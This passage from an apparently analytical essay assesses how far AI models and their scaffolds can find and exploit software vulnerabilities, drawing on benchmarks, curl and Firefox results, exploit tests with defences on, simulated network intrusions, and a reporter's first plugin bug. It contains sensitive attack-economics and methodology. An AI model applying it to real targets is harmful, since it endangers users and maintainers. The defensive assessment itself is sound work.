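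Semgrep and Vidoc Security seem to contradict each other because they gave the models different tasks. Vidoc Security's method split a whole file into chunks, which made the task close to Semgrep's single functions. In the FreeBSD file, one of the 42 chunks contained only the vulnerable function. No person had to know in advance which chunk mattered, so this is a fair use of a scaffold. But the agents given the other 41 chunks could all have raised false alarms, and Vidoc Security doesn't say how many did.

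Choosing the file for the model helped it more. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file, but at $30 each, searching all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million. An attacker who doesn't know where the bug is needs a good way to rank files, a cheaper model or a lot of money.

The OpenBSD results for the two shared models show why it is hard to divide the credit between scaffold and model. Given a whole file and a plain prompt, neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in eight runs. With Vidoc Security's scaffold, Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 failed in all three. The success depended on both the scaffold and the model, although a reader would credit only the scaffold after comparing the two set-ups for Opus 4.6, and only the model after comparing the two models within the scaffold.

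The samples are small, but if the scaffold made no difference to Opus 4.6, the chance that its three successes in eleven runs would all come from Vidoc Security's three runs is 1 in 165. Vidoc Security may also have graded more leniently, because it counted an equivalent root cause as an exact match, but that can't explain the whole difference, since Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs.

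All three firms have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE's business is a system that can use any company's models to find and fix vulnerabilities, and Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system. Vidoc Security concludes that public models are good enough but that companies need a product like its own to use them. Semgrep benefits if plain prompting fails, because it advertises a product that combines models with its scanner and claims that this finds up to eight times as many true positives as the models alone. Anthropic sells access to models, so it has an incentive to credit the model. The three firms' results are more useful than their conclusions and more consistent with one another.

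### Forty bugs from a contest

A better way to measure what a scaffold contributes is to remove parts of it while keeping the models the same. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 known vulnerabilities from the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for automated security systems.

FuzzingBrain V2 first maps which functions in a program call which others. One agent divides the code into features, such as reading the header of an image file, and ranks them by risk. Others examine one function at a time and write down everything suspicious. A verifier rejects the reports it is certain are wrong, and another agent writes inputs meant to trigger the rest. While the model writes its next input, a fuzzer makes random changes to the inputs that failed. The system counts a bug as found only when an input crashes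 the program.

The system found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, had found 29. Claude Code, a general coding agent running Opus 4.5, found 26.

FuzzingBrain V2's lead over Team Atlanta is hard to interpret because Sheng and colleagues ran this comparison after the contest. They used Claude 4.5 models and, having entered an earlier version of the system, knew which vulnerabilities the contest had contained. For each bug, they also gave FuzzingBrain V2 the correct test program for feeding input to the vulnerable code and the correct detector for the error. Contest teams had to run their systems on every combination of test program and detector.

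The comparison with Claude Code is fairer, because Claude Code also received the correct pair. But Claude Code is itself a scaffold, and a person could guide it for up to two hours on each bug, so its score of 26 doesn't measure the model alone. FuzzingBrain V2 had no human guidance and did most of its work with Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model than Opus 4.5. Its lead of ten bugs therefore probably understates how much its scaffold adds to a model working alone.

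The researchers then removed one part at a time.

| Version of FuzzingBrain V2 | Found, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 36 |
| Without the general fuzzer that runs in the background | 35 |
| Without the verifier | 30 |
| Without the division into features | 29 |
| Without tools that show which code an input reached | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer aimed at each suspicious point | 19 |

Feedback from running the program mattered most for hard bugs. Sheng and colleagues classed 12 of the 40 as hard, and the complete system found nine of these. It found only one without the tools that show which code an input reached, and none without the targeted fuzzer. One bug appeared only when the program read a timestamp containing a leap second. The tools showed the agent that its inputs weren't reaching the vulnerable function, and it then tried past leap seconds until one reached it.

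The verifier shows how a scaffold can deal with the base-rate problem. The agents produced 1,030 suspicious points after deduplication, and the verifier passed only 96 of them. Those 96 included 35 of the 36 bugs the system eventually found. The verifier rejected the report of the remaining bug, but the fuzzer found it by starting from an input based on that report.

These losses add up to 39 bugs, more than the system found in total, because many of the bugs needed several parts at once. They therefore can't be read as each part's share of the credit. The model and the scaffold also depend on each other. The fuzzer is an ordinary one unless the model chooses where it looks, and most of the harder suspected bugs the model flags would go unproved without the fuzzer.

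### How much of the scaffold to subtract

A reader who ignores the scaffold will overestimate what an unaided attacker could do. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) suggests how large the error could be. It tested models on finding flaws that let one user open another user's records, in four codebases where the researchers had confirmed 144 such flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 6.5 times as high in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst. Among the models tested without an elaborate scaffold, the best had 5.7 times the recall of the worst, a smaller gap.

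One of the three scaffolds in the comparison is Semgrep's own product, as the company acknowledges, so the best result may overstate how well that product performs. Even so, given the drop from the best result to the worst, readers of an announcement based on the best scaffold would learn little about what someone using the worst could achieve.

Subtracting everything the scaffold adds would underestimate attackers' capability, because attackers can get scaffolds too. AISLE's scanner is a single Python file of about 1,700 lines, and opencode is free. Outsiders cannot download Anthropic's scaffold, but a competent programmer could build something similar from the five steps in Anthropic's post. An attacker with no security training might also manage this by asking a coding model to write it.

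Models also do much of the planning in these scaffolds. In Anthropic's, Mythos Preview ranks the files, and Vidoc Security had the model under test plan its own search. In SRLabs' *beyond fable*, models wrote search prompts for other models to carry out, and prompts from two planners together found more than prompts from either alone. SRLabs also found that adding a second model widened coverage even when it was much smaller than the first. If a model can both plan and carry out the search, counting the plan as outside help understates the model's ability.

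The most useful figure for a defender is therefore what a model achieves with the best scaffold an attacker could download or have a model write. The bare model's score understates this, and the score of the developer's private system may overstate it. The figure will rise as people publish better scaffolds, even if the model doesn't change.

Outsiders can't always obtain that figure. When Semgrep tested Mythos in August 2026, it could use the model only inside Anthropic's own security scanner. Together they found 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%), fewer than most of the other models found with a standard prompt. The scanner looks for many kinds of vulnerability, but Semgrep counted only one kind, and it marked these results differently from those of the other models. The low score may be due to the scanner, the marking or the model, and nobody outside Anthropic could run Mythos in another scaffold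 to find out.

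## Why the published bugs are mostly memory errors in open-source code

About 70% of the CVE records on Anthropic's November list are for memory errors. In curl, a C program that several AI companies searched over the same period, the share is 17%. Daniel Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026 that his team had confirmed 81 curl vulnerabilities so far that year, and that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them.

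curl may be unusual, because Stenberg and its other maintainers have spent decades closing off memory errors. But C code evidently contains plenty of other flaws, and few of them appear among Anthropic's published finds. Maintainers may fix simple memory errors sooner, which would bring those out of embargo first. A more important reason is probably that a machine can confirm a memory error without human help, as long as it has the source code.

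### How a crash confirms a bug

A C program can read or write past the end of a block of memory with no visible effect. It often just reads or overwrites whatever is stored next to the block and carries on. Sanitizers are tools that make such errors visible, and the best known is AddressSanitizer, which Anthropic uses. Compiling the program's source code with an extra option adds a check before each read and write. The compiled program records which bytes it may use, leaves forbidden gaps between blocks, and marks a block as forbidden after releasing it. It runs more slowly but otherwise does the same job.

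The model reads the code, identifies a possible error and writes an input that should trigger it, such as a malformed video file. If the error is real and the input reaches the faulty line, the check there fails, and the program stops and prints the type of error and its position in the code. A second run with the same input shows whether the crash is repeatable. If the error is not real, the program finishes normally and the scaffold can discard the candidate without anyone reading a false report.

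This makes a low success rate affordable. If a candidate costs *g* to produce and *c* to check, and a share *q* of candidates are real, the average cost of a confirmed bug is

(*g* + *c*) / *q*.

Suppose a candidate costs $5 to produce and one in 20 is real. If an automatic check costs a cent per candidate, each confirmed bug costs about $100. If an expert who charges $100 an hour spends half an hour on each candidate instead, each confirmed bug costs $1,100. The expert can also check only about 80 candidates in a working week, whereas a few rented servers could run thousands of crash tests a day.

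The crash detector also keeps false positives close to zero. Carlini and colleagues say they had not yet seen one in their search of FFmpeg, and there were none among Opus 4.6's 112 Firefox reports. The same model did much worse when the security company ZeroPath gave it 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities (Walker 2026, *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*). With good prompts and tools it found up to 28.5% of them, but it also raised many false alarms. ZeroPath sells a more elaborate system, and the two tests differ in more than the crash detector. Still, the contrast suggests that the lack of false positives in Firefox owed more to the crash detector than to the model's judgement.

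A crash proves that a memory error exists, but not that an attacker could use it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. If the 22 came from the same 112 reports, as seems likely, only about a fifth of the real bugs were vulnerabilities.

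The detector can also make a bug look less serious than it is. In 2024 a fuzzer found a flaw in the Linux kernel's network filtering and classified it as an illegal read, because the kernel's version of the detector reports the first bad access. The code then wrote to the same forbidden memory, and a write is far more useful to an attacker than a read. Mythos Preview later turned this known bug into an exploit that gives root access, in half a day and for under $1,000.

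### Anthropic's four reasons

Carlini and colleagues explain why the bugs in their April announcement are mainly memory-safety bugs. They give four reasons, roughly in order of priority:

- Operating systems, browsers and other critical software mostly use C and C++, which allow memory errors.
- People audit this software so often that the easy bugs are gone, which makes the remaining ones a good test of a model.
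- Tools such as AddressSanitizer make memory errors particularly easy to verify.
- The team has a lot of experience with exploiting memory errors, so it can validate them faster.

Memory errors are important targets because critical software uses C and C++, and a flaw there can affect billions of machines. Heavy auditing of this code makes the bugs found in it a better test. Memory errors are also easy to verify, and the team has experience with them, so checking the finds takes less work.

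Of the four reasons, ease of checking most clearly favours memory errors over other bugs in the same code. Importance explains why the team searched operating systems and browsers, but it doesn't fully explain the focus on memory errors, because these programs also contain logic bugs. Anthropic's researchers found one in the Linux kernel. The kernel reveals an internal memory address by design, which helps attackers get around a defence that relies on hiding such addresses. A sanitizer wouldn't report this bug, because the kernel never accesses memory that it shouldn't. Heavy auditing doesn't favour memory errors either, since auditors look for both kinds of bug.

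Severity may be a fifth reason. A memory error can let an attacker run code of their choice, which many logic bugs cannot. Stenberg describes a memory error that Anthropic reported in September as one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. It could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. The attack depends on so many conditions that he expects most attempts to cause only a crash, but his team still rated its severity high.

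The team's experience is a separate factor from the model. If Anthropic had staffed the project with web security specialists, the same model might have produced a list full of login bypasses. XBOW's engineers built it to test websites, and its record consists of web flaws.

The crash detector, AddressSanitizer, also helps explain why the published finds are mostly in open-source code. It needs the source because it adds its checks during compilation. With open-source code, the team can also run the program in an isolated container and more easily publish a detailed account once the maintainers have fixed the flaw.

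AI models can also search closed-source software, but this takes an extra step. To find the closed-source flaws that Carlini and colleagues claim, Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, then searched that code and checked suspected flaws against the compiled program.

### Logic bugs and the missing alarm

Logic bugs don't set off a crash detector, so Carlini and colleagues lose their near-perfect check, as they acknowledge.

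A written rule about how the code should behave can sometimes replace the crash detector. Anthropic's researchers used this method, called property-based testing, on Python packages, and the company says it suits many kinds of logic bug that cause security problems. But someone has to get the rule right, and the model got it wrong in the Easter date case.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a benchmark designed for logic bugs, which Anthropic published in December 2026. It has 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the SQLite database, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave the model the source code from before each fix. In the informed trials they also told it what rule the code was supposed to follow, while in the blind trials it had to work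 out the rule itself.

They compared four methods, all with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and checks whether suspected bugs are real. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show that the code always follows its rules, and a gap in the argument may point to a bug. The third method combines the model with a fuzzer, and the fourth combines it with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead the program to a given point.

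| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found when told the rule, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 that the model suspected |

Fuzzing and symbolic execution are good at getting a program into unusual states, but neither detects by itself that a state is wrong. Supplying the rule that defines a wrong state barely improved the fuzzing results. In the symbolic execution trials that included the rule, the model identified 13 bugs just by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them.

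Being given the rule greatly helped the two methods that rely on reading. Mythos 5 could find nearly all the bugs when told the rule, but often failed to work it out from the code. The informed scores are still generous, because a database like SQLite follows an enormous number of rules and the researchers told the model which of them the code had broken. AISLE's hint about wraparound gave similar help with the OpenBSD flaw. Giving the model SQLite's full documentation instead would probably produce a score between the blind and informed ones.

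The scoring also relied on the bug having already been fixed. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that gave different results in the old and fixed versions of the program. This comparison replaced the crash detector. Nobody has a fixed version of a program whose bug is still unknown, so neither a developer nor an attacker could confirm a new logic bug this way.

The scores also don't measure precision. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and allowed up to 1,000 inputs per run, so a bug counted as found even if only one of 3,000 inputs worked. They assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the bug. The blind fuzzing trials partly support this, because fuzzing found none of the bugs, and it would probably have found at least one if lucky inputs were common.

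Newer models did far better at blind code review. Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug across three runs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The four-bug difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 could be chance, but the rise from one to 15 could not. Mythos 5.2's success rate in a single run was between 24% and 71%, depending on how often it found the same bug in more than one run.

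Some of the 21 bugs had been public for years, so the models could have read about them in training. To check for this, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Memory is at best a partial explanation for the results, because Mythos 5 missed ten of the bugs in blind review and then found nearly all of them once it knew the rule. In separate tests, the researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs in four other systems:

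- macOS;
- the Rust compiler;
- Caliptra, a security component for computer chips;
- the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run inside the kernel.

The scarcity of published logic bugs therefore doesn't show that models can't find them. However, every bug in the benchmark changes the output of a single program. A flaw that lets one customer of an online shop open another customer's orders may produce a normal page, so a tester has to know who is logged in and what that person is allowed to see.

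A login bypass is in one respect easier to find than a bug in SQLite, because anyone can guess the rule it breaks. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview identified the rule that a login function should admit only authorised users, and found several ways to become an administrator without logging in. An attacker can put such a rule in the prompt, which makes the search more like an informed trial than a blind one.

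### What attackers exploit

Attackers often choose different software. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities as newly exploited in the first half of the year. A third were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of these were in WordPress plugins.

WordPress and most of its rivals use languages such as PHP and JavaScript, which manage memory for the programmer, so very few of their flaws can be memory errors. Even if every other flaw on VulnCheck's list were a memory error, memory errors would make up about two-thirds of the list, slightly less than the 70% on Anthropic's. The true share must be much lower, because the list also includes, for example, 28 flaws in AI products, and much of that software uses Python or JavaScript.

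Attackers also frequently target network edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a private network to the internet. VulnCheck names 13 manufacturers with newly exploited flaws, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks. Many of these devices run C code with memory errors, but the manufacturers rarely publish the source, so an outsider usually can't rebuild the software with a sanitizer.

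Condon (2026), in *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)*, identified 25 flaws published in 2026 that both attackers and researchers had repeatedly worked on. State-sponsored and other sophisticated attackers continued to target network edge products heavily, while researchers prioritised AI platforms and open-source code.

Developers have less reason to search some of the devices that attackers value most. In a VulnCheck report on edge devices, Garrity (2026) found that 65% of the vulnerabilities exploited by botnets (networks of hijacked machines) were in products that the manufacturer had stopped, or had probably stopped, supporting. A company that searches for bugs to get them fixed achieves little by reporting one in a router that nobody will patch, although an attacker may be able to use that bug for years.

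Lists of exploited flaws also have selection effects. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. WordPress's share would be smaller if they watched it less closely. Home routers have no equivalent specialists, so attacks on them may go unnoticed more often. Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 actively exploited flaws and emphasised operating systems, application frameworks and products for managing networks and security. Operating systems contain a lot of C code, so memory errors matter to attackers too.

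The AI-credited flaws that attackers later exploited are in a similar mix of software. VulnCheck lists 11 affected products, including Windows, the Linux kernel and two content management systems, Ghost and ChanCMS. Eleven products are too few to show which kind of AI-found bug attackers prefer.

### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

Even among well-known open-source programs, results vary greatly. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws in Firefox. The first scan of curl with the model led to one confirmed vulnerability, which the maintainers rated low severity.

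Stenberg had signed up to use Mythos through a programme for open-source projects but never received access. Someone with access scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May. The three false positives described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns programmers about. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, which Stenberg found well explained and mostly accurate. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", but said it might do much better on other software.

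Firefox is a far larger program than curl, so the totals of 271 flaws and one flaw aren't directly comparable. The scan found one flaw in 178,000 lines of curl. At that rate, a program with 271 flaws would have about 48 million lines. Firefox has tens of millions, so the number of flaws per line may not differ much. Firefox also runs JavaScript that any website can supply, which gives an attacker many more ways to push it into an unexpected state.

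The method probably mattered too. According to the curl report's notes, copies of the model read files in parallel, and the model then re-read the source to verify each suspected bug. The notes don't mention running curl with a sanitizer. If the model only read the code, it had to rely on its own judgement of whether a suspected bug was real, which could explain the false positives.

Other searches have since found many more flaws in curl.

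| Search of curl | Reported as vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl's maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1, low severity |
| AISLE, over roughly a year | no count | 35 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, September 2026 | 1 | 1, high severity |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5, all low severity |

Anthropic's OSS Scanner regularly scans open-source projects that enrol. In its November batch, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the maintainers classed 36 of these as ordinary bugs. Precision was therefore 91% counting anything in the code that needed fixing, but 11% counting only vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so they might have classed a few more reports as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

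These later finds show that the May result is a poor guide to the number of flaws in curl. In *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), written about three weeks after the scan, Stenberg expected the year's total to reach 30 published vulnerabilities by the end of June. By November his team had confirmed 81, about 50 more. Some of those 50 may be in code written after the scan, but curl is old, so most were probably already there, which would mean the scan missed dozens.

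Mythos may also have missed the most serious curl bug, a high-severity memory error in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages. Anthropic reported the bug in September. The May report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, though it included the HTTP/2 code among the parts covered. Unless someone introduced the bug over the summer, Mythos read the relevant code without spotting it. That would be understandable, because the error appears only after a particular sequence of events during an upload.

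A reader who saw only the Firefox total would overestimate what the model could do to a program like curl. The May scan alone would also have been misleading, because AI tools could find more in curl within a few months than that scan suggested.

### Is well-tested code the harder test?

One could argue that the published finds are more impressive because companies and volunteers have fuzzed and audited Firefox, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel for years. By this argument, a model that can find new bugs there should find far more in software that nobody has checked.

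Experience with curl supports part of this argument. Before the Mythos scan, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already searched the code with AI, and their findings led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Stenberg says that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that finding new ones slowly gets harder. He expects any project that has never used such tools to find a huge number of flaws once it does. He also attributes curl's resistance to safeguards its developers built in, which most software lacks, including limits on how large data can grow and others that prevent whole classes of memory error.

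Fuzzing mostly removes the bugs that fuzzers can find. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 works more like a human researcher, for example by looking at past fixes and then searching for similar uncorrected mistakes. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found appears only when a video frame is divided into tens of thousands of slices instead of the usual handful. Random changes to a video file would almost never produce such a frame. Years of fuzzing may therefore have left many of the bugs that a model can find by reading code, which would make FFmpeg an easier target for a model than its reputation suggests.

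AI models also have more information about famous programs than about neglected ones. Stenberg points out that models have trained on curl's code for years and that the project is extremely well documented. This should help a model most with logic bugs, where the hard part is often working out what the code is supposed to do. A model searching an obscure router's software may have neither documentation nor readable source code.

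Skill at finding memory errors may not carry over to other flaws. In Semgrep's test on flaws that let one user open another's records, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups for recall, although its precision was in the upper half. An openly available model that cost $4.29 per run beat it on both measures. The ranking is weak evidence about the model itself because Mythos was restricted to Anthropic's scanner. But web flaws of this kind are common, and the result does not support the idea that a model that excels at finding bugs in Firefox will do even better on neglected websites.

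The argument holds better for some software than for others, and it is probably right about WordPress plugins. Their source is usually public, anyone can install a test copy of WordPress for free, and many plugins have never been audited. Some of their flaws can also be tested for automatically, as XBOW does by checking whether injected code runs in a browser. An attacker with a good model could well find more flaws in these plugins than the published results in hardened C code would suggest.

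The argument is much weaker for a firewall with closed software. The attacker first has to get the software, may need to reconstruct its source code, and then needs a device or a convincing imitation of one to test on. The device may contain many more bugs than Firefox, but each costs more to find and confirm. Results from Firefox therefore don't show whether the attacker would find more or fewer bugs for the same money.

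## From a found bug to an attack by someone without a laboratory

Finding a bug is only the first step of an attack. The attacker then has to trigger the bug, build a reliable exploit, get the exploit to a real victim and gain something from the access.

| Step | What the attacker needs | Does a published find show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A flaw in software that victims use | Yes, in software the developer chose |
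| Trigger | An input that sets the flaw off | Usually, for memory errors, because the crash is the proof |
| Exploit | Reliable control despite the target's defences | Only if there is an exploit, and some tests switch defences off |
| Reach | A way to deliver the exploit without getting caught | Rarely, because most developers test on their own machines |
| Profit | Money, data or influence from the access | No |

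The chance of a profitable attack is the product of the chances of the five steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If an attacker can reach a suitable victim only one time in ten, the overall chance cannot exceed 10%, even with a model that never fails at the first three steps.

### Firefox without its sandbox

Anthropic's best-known exploit result concerns the third step. Opus 4.6 exploited known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72%) and gained partial control in another 29.

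The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's tests published at release, describes the conditions. The researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and ran five trials on each group. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript cannot normally do. The JavaScript engine ran in a program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but without the process sandbox or the browser's other layered defences. To attack an ordinary Firefox user, an attacker would also need a way out of the sandbox.

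Nearly every success in the 250 trials used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model started from. The researchers removed those two bugs and ran the test again. Across both versions, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 72% is therefore the chance that the model finds a usable bug in a group of crashes and exploits it. The share of Firefox bugs it can exploit may be much lower, but an attacker who needs only one bug would care more about the 72%. Help Net Security cautions that Anthropic designed and ran this test and that nobody has independently replicated it.

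### The OSS-Fuzz ladder and the Linux kernel

A crash is much easier to produce than an exploit. In its single-run test on about 7,000 entry points to OSS-Fuzz projects, Anthropic graded results from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, full control of what the program does next.

| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | 595 |
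| Levels 3 and 4 | 1, at level 3 | a handful |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced at least twice as many minor crashes as the older models, but its main advance was at the most severe level. Only about one in 60 of its crashes gave full control, so treating every crash as a potential attack would greatly overstate the threat.

The Linux kernel shows the same gap. Several thousand scans produced no remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. Mythos Preview did write nearly a dozen local exploits, each chaining two to four bugs. One defence is that the kernel loads at a random address, so an attacker who can overwrite memory also needs a bug that reveals where to write.

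A local exploit works only for someone who can already run code on the machine, perhaps with a stolen password. The Linux exploits that OpenAI announced also start from an ordinary user's account, so an attacker would need another way into the machine before using them.

### Exploit tests with the defences on

Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 measured exploitation more systematically. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. Each agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the first two steps were already done. It then had two hours to run code it had no permission to run.

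The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences, such as randomised memory addresses, switched off. They then switched the defences on and retested each model only on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off, of 898 | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's attempts cost $34.55 each on average, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. With the defences off, that was roughly $260 per exploit. If a full run with the defences on cost the same and yielded only the 21 exploits that still worked, each would cost about $1,500.

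These scores may understate what an attacker could do. Each agent had one attempt per flaw, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks at the end. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit.

The scoring rule matters even more, because a success counted only if the agent used the assigned flaw, and agents often took control through a different one. With those cases included, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the two models were closer in usefulness to an attacker than in their official scores. However, some of the programs were old versions, and the models may have learned about other flaws in them in training.

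*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI models on 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, with the engine's usual defences on. Each model was given the patch for each flaw and up to 300 turns, and was scored on how far it got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and could often cause a crash, but rarely got further. Of those eight, only GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice, on one flaw, and only when it was used in OpenAI's own coding tool.

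Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, but only 17 of the 185 V8 flaws (9%) in ExploitGym with the defences on. ExploitBench supplied the patch, which ExploitGym withheld, and the 44% is the best of three trials. ExploitBench also took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, whereas some of ExploitGym's were crashes found by fuzzers, which are often hard to exploit. An exploit success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the bugs and the help provided.

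*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a complete V8 exploit gives control of something like one browser tab. It also reports that, for one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one try before someone notices.

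These rates are out of date for the strongest models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks and matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in overall cyber performance.

### Reaching a victim and profiting

There is much less evidence on the last two steps. Mythos Preview's system card describes tests in which outside partners gave an early version of the model simulated company networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model completed one attack, estimated to take an expert ten hours or more, by moving from machine to machine until it reached its goal.

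The simulated networks had no active defences and little monitoring. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security. It failed on a simulated industrial control network, though it might have succeeded with more computing, since it was still improving when it reached the limit. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox.

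The closest thing to a test of whether AI attacks can make a profit uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. Cheng and colleagues had models attack copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million.

Smart contracts are a special case, because anyone can reach them and a successful exploit pays out at once. With most other software, the attacker must also find something to steal or persuade the victim to pay. The researchers knew that every contract they tested had a flaw worth exploiting, and they counted the best of eight attempts. A thief would have to find such a contract before anyone else did, then move the money without getting caught.

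### Two cases of beginners

Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight, completing the first three steps. This shows that security training was not always necessary, but someone without their engineering background and access to the restricted model might have failed.

A second case comes closer to an unaided attacker. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free models. Otto is a reporter at CyberScoop, which covers computer security, and says he is "better with words than code".

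Otto had a lot of help, mostly from the models. Gemini Flash 3.8 recommended popular, well-made software that was complex enough to hide a mistake. It suggested WordPress plugins, particularly those that manage files. Otto chose WPIDE, which lets a site's administrators edit and run code on the server and has more than 40,000 active installations. The AI told him to install it and search its files for a specific piece of text, and explained unfamiliar terms. His job had also taught him roughly how vulnerability research works and where to report a flaw. An outside organisation confirmed the find within 24 hours of his report.

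The flaw is a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into sending commands the administrator never intended. An attacker would still have to find sites with the plugin and get their administrators to trigger the forged request. Otto tested the flaw but did not attack anyone's site, so he completed the first two steps and perhaps part of the third.

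One plugin is weak evidence for a conclusion as broad as Otto's, that for many classes of bugs "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". Other beginners may have spent six hours and found nothing, and so had nothing to write an article about. We also can't learn much about hardened software from his success. He avoided Linux because thousands of researchers already examine it, and a browser engine would have required knowledge of memory and defences that a plugin does not.

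But many attackers don't need to attack a hardened target, and WordPress plugins already appear often on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. For someone who runs a small website, Otto's afternoon of work may be more relevant than any of the Firefox results.

### What exploitation records can measure

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. Poireault reports that this rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for all vulnerabilities. One might expect a higher rate if AI-found bugs were unusually useful to attackers. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs from Project Glasswing.

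With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and it may rise as attackers catch up. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* points out that the large AI search programmes ran for only part of the period. Glasswing began in April, and the programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI began in May. Half of the exploited flaws were exploited at least 80 days after publication, so many of the bugs these programmes found had not been public long enough to show whether attackers would exploit them.

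Garrity takes the evidence so far to mean that frontier models are more likely to help defenders than attackers. This is reasonable for bugs that defenders find and report. But the 1.3% is

P(attackers exploit the bug | someone publicly credits an AI with finding it),

and it cannot reveal how often attackers find bugs with AI themselves. Suppose criminals had used a model to find 20 zero-days and attacked companies with all of them. The criminals would not have told anyone about the model, so all 20 would count as ordinary vulnerabilities. The rate for AI-credited bugs would still be 1.3%.

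Attackers are more likely to have found a flaw themselves if they exploited it on or before the day it was published. Flaws exploited that early made up 23% of VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, or about 116, down from 29% in 2025. A surge in zero-days that attackers found with AI should have raised this share, so the fall is evidence against such a surge in early 2026. The evidence is weak because some attackers may not have been caught yet and the records don't show how the 116 flaws were found.

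### Google's criminal zero-day

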